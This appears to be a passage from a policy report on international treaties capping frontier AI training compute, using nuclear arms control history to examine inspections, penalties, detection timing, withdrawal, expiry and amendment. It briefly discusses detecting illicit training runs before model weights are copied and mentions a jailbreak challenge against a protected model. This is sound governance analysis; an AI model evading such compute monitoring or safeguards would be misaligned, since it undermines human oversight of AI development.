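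The right to demand an inspection may still deter some states, but probably less with each year that nobody uses it. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly allowance of short-notice inspections, which it could use without accusing anyone. An AI agreement could do the same, as long as the allowance was generous, because governments with only three inspections a year would hoard them, as Dean predicted.

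### Penalties in AI proposals

Few AI proposals cover enforcement in much detail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds hardly any concrete methods likely to change what the major powers do, and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as tighter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

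The draft agreement on superintelligence is more detailed. According to MIRI's summary, if the American–Chinese executive council confirms a violation, it can order more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI work, require the violator to give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council decides by unanimous consent, and the summary includes no exception for when one of its two members is accused. Either country could apparently block a finding against itself, as the permanent members of the Security Council can.

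Automatic rules would remove that veto. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose them only for starting inspections, which seems wise, because automatic penalties worked poorly for the United States. In the 1990s American law required sanctions on foreign companies and agencies that helped spread missiles. President Clinton admitted in 1998 that such a law puts "enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge" the facts. According to Ford, the Clinton administration avoided acknowledging for years that China had sent missiles to Pakistan because it did not want to punish China.

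False alarms are another reason to keep penalties separate from triggers. Suppose that 10 out of 200 data centres are breaking the rules, and that sensors flag 90 per cent of the violators and 10 per cent of the others. The sensors will flag nine violators and 19 innocent data centres, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. An unnecessary inspection is a nuisance, but sanctions against the owners of 19 innocent data centres would probably wreck the agreement.

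The draft's most controversial provision is Article XII, which lets members use cyber or military action against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. Members may act only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. They must explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to others and end the action once the dangerous work stops. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

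One objection is that this would license attacks based on weak evidence. The drafters cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but that chapter requires the Security Council to authorise force beforehand, whereas the draft provides for a review of whether an attack was justified. MIRI replies that a government that believed a rival's project might kill everyone would consider attacking whatever the treaty's terms. Written conditions, inspections and a procedure for disputes would give it other options first. This is a fair defence of spelling out the conditions, but it does not improve the evidence, and the forged documents about Iraqi uranium show how badly a government can misjudge evidence.

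As with MAIM, a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, so the realistic penalties between the United States and China are economic ones and a renewed AI race. Article XII would be useful mostly for protecting their agreement against outsiders, but the threat of force would do little to deter the most capable potential violators.

### When detection comes too late

Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the trained model "provides information, not a warning". A one-terabyte model file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second data-centre link. Once a copy exists, detection fails Nitze's test, because the other side can no longer be sure of denying the cheat the benefit of the violation.

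The monitoring therefore has to work while the chips are still running. Gan's threshold assumes that the leading country has a year to detect a breakout by its rival. At the same rate of monitoring, the chance of catching a 100-day training run is only about 10 per cent. Catching 90 per cent of such runs would take about 22 times as much monitoring.

Slow procedures could also undo the benefit of fast detection. In the five days that the draft agreement gives a state to answer an inquiry, a data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples could do 17 times as much computing as the draft allows for a training run. An agreement for AI should therefore reverse the usual order and stop suspect work before investigating it. The draft lets inspectors do this for declared runs. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, stopping the whole data centre for five days would cost about $24 million.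 That would be a large loss if the alarm were false, but a compensation fund could cover it.

Late detection would still have some value. A state with an illegal model needs many chips to run it at scale, and other countries could cut off its chip supply, strengthen their own defences or resume their own development. But the time they have to respond shrinks as computing power grows. In Gan's example, a country that starts cheating at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts a year later, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts two years later, it needs 5.7. So a monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

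## Setting how long an agreement lasts and how it ends

An agreement that suits its members when they sign it may stop suiting them if the technology or the balance of power changes. Its drafters therefore have to decide how long it will last, how a member may leave and who can change its terms. Some nuclear treaties expire on a set date and others run indefinitely, but nearly all let a member withdraw after giving notice.

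| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal | How it ended, if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | In force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | US withdrew in June 2002 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
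| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus at most 5 | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, or longer if the state is at war | In force |

### How New START ran out

New START took effect in February 2011. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks and failed. Washington and Moscow extended the treaty on February 3, 2021, two days before it was due to expire, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. They could not extend it again, because Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* allowed no more than five extra years.

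By the end, much of New START had stopped working. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. NTI's *The End of New START* records that the American government detected no breakout, but said in three consecutive annual reports that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was observing the warhead limit.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing in its place.

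American officials wanted a different treaty because New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and some of its newest long-range ones, and did not bind China, whose arsenal was growing fast. But another year of the old limits would not have prevented talks about a new treaty. On the day New START expired, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared both sides free of any obligation. Six days later, Foreign Minister Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In August, a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

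The three-way summit in Shenzhen in November produced no steps toward limits either. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points to one possible opening. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the other two powers make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

Earlier treaties had lapsed with less damage. When SALT I expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated SALT II. START I expired fourteen months before New START took effect, and there were no inspections in between. Both times, the two sides wanted the next treaty. An expiry date gives negotiators a useful deadline when everyone wants a successor, but it also lets a party that doesn't want one leave without having to justify its decision. President Bush had to give notice and state his reasons to leave the ABM Treaty, whereas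 Washington could let New START's limits lapse without formally answering Putin's public offer to keep observing them.

A lapse would be more dangerous for an AI agreement than for a nuclear one. Lavrov's promise had some value because loading extra warheads onto hundreds of missiles takes time. When a cap on training expires, the chips may already be installed and connected, and a developer could start a larger run the same day.

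### Leaving by notice

A treaty of unlimited duration doesn't expire, but its members can still withdraw. New START, the NPT and the ABM Treaty all let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized its supreme interests", or words to that effect. The member decides for itself whether this has happened.

Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on December 13, 2001, saying that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. When the Soviet Union signed START I, it had warned that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I. Russia nevertheless stayed in START I and signed another treaty with Bush, though it declared itself no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

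North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it had to wait only the one remaining day of the notice period. Many governments do not accept this argument, and the treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea still belongs.

Withdrawal clauses therefore do little to stop a state that has decided to leave. They require it to announce and explain its decision, and they give the other parties some months to react. A state that cares about neither its reputation nor their reaction can ignore even these requirements.

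### The NPT's reviews

The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further periods, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In 1994 Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who had helped to draft it, warned that the treaty might not be extended and could even lose its legitimacy, according to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research group. The members agreed to extend it indefinitely in May 1995 without a vote. States without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain in return for promises such as the test ban. Since then they have had only the review conferences, held roughly every five years.

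The 2026 conference ended in New York on May 22, after four weeks. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft outcome, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. The early draft had called for a successor to New START and for human control over nuclear weapons, and had stated that indefinite extension of the treaty did not mean indefinite possession of the weapons. None of this remained in the last version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

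Even the shorter draft failed, mainly over a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the paragraph, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward. The 2022 conference had failed over a Ukrainian nuclear power station occupied by Russia, and the 2015 conference over a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

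None of these failures changed anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. Some diplomats conclude that the treaty does not need an agreed document. Hassan Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, disagrees in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). He argues that a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued acceptance as well as its text, and that three failures in a row leave it weaker. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed, and no wave of withdrawals followed. But the members last agreed on a substantive outcome in 2010 and will not meet for another review until 2031, so they will have gone at least 21 years without a new agreed outcome.

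The NPT is a good model for keeping an AI agreement in force but a poor one for keeping it up to date. The conference rules allow a vote if consensus fails, but by custom nobody calls one, so a single dispute about Iran or Ukraine can block agreement on everything else. An AI agreement would do better to settle its technical limits in a separate body from the one where members argue about each other's conduct.

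### The decline of verified agreements

New START was one of the last of its kind. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how their members' compliance was overseen. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University and four categories:

- verified compliance, where an independent body such as the IAEA has access and can confirm what states report;
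- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, where members can raise concerns but no procedure binds anyone;
- no oversight.

The last category was the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent of the total. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues call this decline the "Great Expiry" and blame the loss of a political condition, mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability.

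These figures come from a two-day research event and need careful reading. Under New START and the INF Treaty, the parties sent their own inspectors rather than relying on an independent body, and SALT I, which the article lists among the period's achievements, had no inspections at all. The category of verified agreements must therefore include some that don't meet its definition. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires members to accept IAEA safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the count of none for the 2000s. A simple count also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the NPT, and some agreements need little oversight. The article's heading states that 40 per cent of regulated weapons have no oversight, but the data support a different claim.

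Governments made most of their verified agreements in a short period around the end of the Cold War, and several have since ended without replacement. It is unclear whether a lack of trust prevented more agreements, because inspections are most useful to governments that distrust each other.

Wan and colleagues recommend copying the campaign against cluster munitions, in which willing states set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and produced a convention that 111 states signed, though not the United States, Russia or China. This approach might work for a norm against certain autonomous weapons, but a cap on frontier training would limit almost nothing if the United States and China did not join.

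### When is the purpose achieved?

Nuclear treaties contain a good deal about early withdrawal but very little about what would count as success. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight agreements or families of agreements: START and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the 2017 ban treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None states the conditions under which it will have achieved its purpose and can end. This hardly matters for most of them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, are not waiting for biological weapons to become acceptable. It would matter a great deal for an agreement to hold back AI until it is safe, because many members would want the technology.

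Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a cap on training compute, which members raise in steps as conditions are met. He judges each possible condition by four criteria, in order of importance. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. The second is how much sovereignty it leaves to members. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that it has been met, and the fourth is precedent, or whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

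| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all members must agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
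| Safety research and preparedness have advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings are generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but writes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. Existing models might also behave well while stronger ones would not.

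Progress in safety is the only condition he rates high for accuracy, and it is hard to turn into a test. He describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers to all ten test questions, and nobody succeeded. When the challenge opened to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have relaxed the limit too early. The MIRI draft's condition, an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, is similarly hard to test because someone has to decide who counts as an expert and how many dissenters are too many.

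Finke would set a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. He takes the idea of agreeing in stages from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments agreed to study the ozone layer. They adopted binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, setting limits first and the terms for removing them later, because AI develops much faster than ozone loss.

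### Testing the four-month notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice. If a country outside the agreement was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre, members need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because, according to Epoch AI, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, though the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. In an older study of 86 agreements, roughly seven out of ten required longer notice.

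The figure holds only if a member gives notice on the day construction begins. That is optimistic, since Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict an outsider's growth in computing. The table shows how long before or after the outsider's data centre opens a member would be free to train.

| Time to build | Notice given at once | Notice given 2 months later | Notice given 6 months later |
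|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months late | 5 months late | 9 months late |
| 4 months | Same day | 2 months late | 6 months late |
| 12 months | 8 months early | 6 months early | 2 months early |

The top row is plausible if the cap is low. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a 100-day run needs only about 290 of the chips in the earlier examples, which would draw about 0.4 megawatts and could be installed in an existing building within weeks. So four months is a reasonable notice period for a high cap that only a huge new site could reach, but too long for a low one.

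The notice period may be too short if the member that leaves is the United States or China. Either country already has the data centres, so the other members would have only the notice period to change its mind or prepare. MIRI's draft agreement sets that period at twelve months. An agreement could serve both needs by letting members lift the cap together at short notice when an outsider approaches it, but requiring a year's notice from a member that leaves alone.

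Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was a relative success. That treaty is better evidence for barring withdrawal for a fixed period than for barring it permanently. It bound its members for nearly fifteen years, and Japan gave notice that it would leave almost as soon as the treaty allowed. Even without a withdrawal clause, international law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and a government that felt threatened would probably claim that one had occurred.

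### Changing the definitions

A compute cap has to change even while everyone wants to keep it, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years. If members revised their limits only then, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the compute needed by a factor of 27 between meetings, and a tenfold yearly gain would cut it by a factor of 1,000. Finke's five-year cap would also loosen as algorithms improved.

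Nuclear treaties gave their standing commissions little power over such changes. Under New START, a party that saw a new kind of long-range weapon emerging had the right to raise it in the joint commission, which could change technical procedures but not the parties' substantive obligations. Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover the nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile it was developing, and the commission could not overrule it.

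The ABM Treaty's drafters tried harder to plan for new technology. They agreed that if defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, appeared, the parties would discuss limits on them and amend the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop such defences, announced a new reading of the treaty that allowed it to test them. Several of the treaty's American negotiators objected. The commission had no power to impose penalties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), and could not settle a dispute like this one.

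Amending the treaty worked when both sides wanted it, as in 1974, when they cut the number of permitted defence sites from two each to one. It worked badly in the 1990s, when they tried to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it didn't limit. The talks began in 1993 and ended with signed documents in September 1997. President Clinton never sent them to the Senate, so they had not taken effect when Bush gave notice of withdrawal in 2001.

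The NPT is harder still to amend. A majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, must approve a change and then ratify it. The treaty has never been amended, so its 1967 cut-off date still keeps India from joining as a nuclear-weapon state. The rigidity is useful here because an easier rule would reward states for building the bomb.

The Montreal Protocol is a better model for an AI threshold. Its members can tighten controls on a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority includes most rich and most developing members. The change then binds all members without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires a formal amendment. An AI agreement could set its purpose and main prohibitions in the treaty, and put the compute threshold and the maximum size of an unmonitored chip cluster in an annex that a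 technical body revises every few months. The United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them, but they could agree in advance on a formula for updating these limits and require a joint decision only to depart from it.

An easy procedure may still go unused. The IAEA's significant quantities, for example, have not changed since 1980, even though the NPT does not fix them.

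### Too long or too short

People who doubt an AI limit often fear that it will never end. The NPT gives them some grounds, since its members made a 25-year treaty permanent and, in practice, made the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states permanent too. An AI cap would also gain self-interested defenders. Companies already selling models might like a rule that kept newcomers from overtaking them, and a government that was ahead might block any relaxation that helped its rival. While the cap lasted, everyone would lose whatever medicines and growth the models it prevented might have brought.

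The opposite danger is that the cap ends before anyone has made AI safer. Finke notes that developers who expect a cap to lapse would use its last months to prepare for a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal date. His own scheme carries this risk because the cap ends unless members agree on conditions or an extension. A single major power that wanted to race could therefore end the cap by refusing to agree to either.

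The rule for a deadlock therefore matters a great deal. New START's limits expired, while the NPT let its members decide only how long to extend it. An AI agreement could follow the NPT and continue for a further fixed period, perhaps two years, unless its members chose a different length. Members could still withdraw, so the cap could not bind a great power forever, but a government that wanted to end it would have to say so openly and give the others time to respond. Some governments might refuse to sign on those terms. They would have to weigh the risk of a cap that lasts too long against the risk that a lapsed cap could not be restored, because someone may have trained the forbidden model in the meantime.
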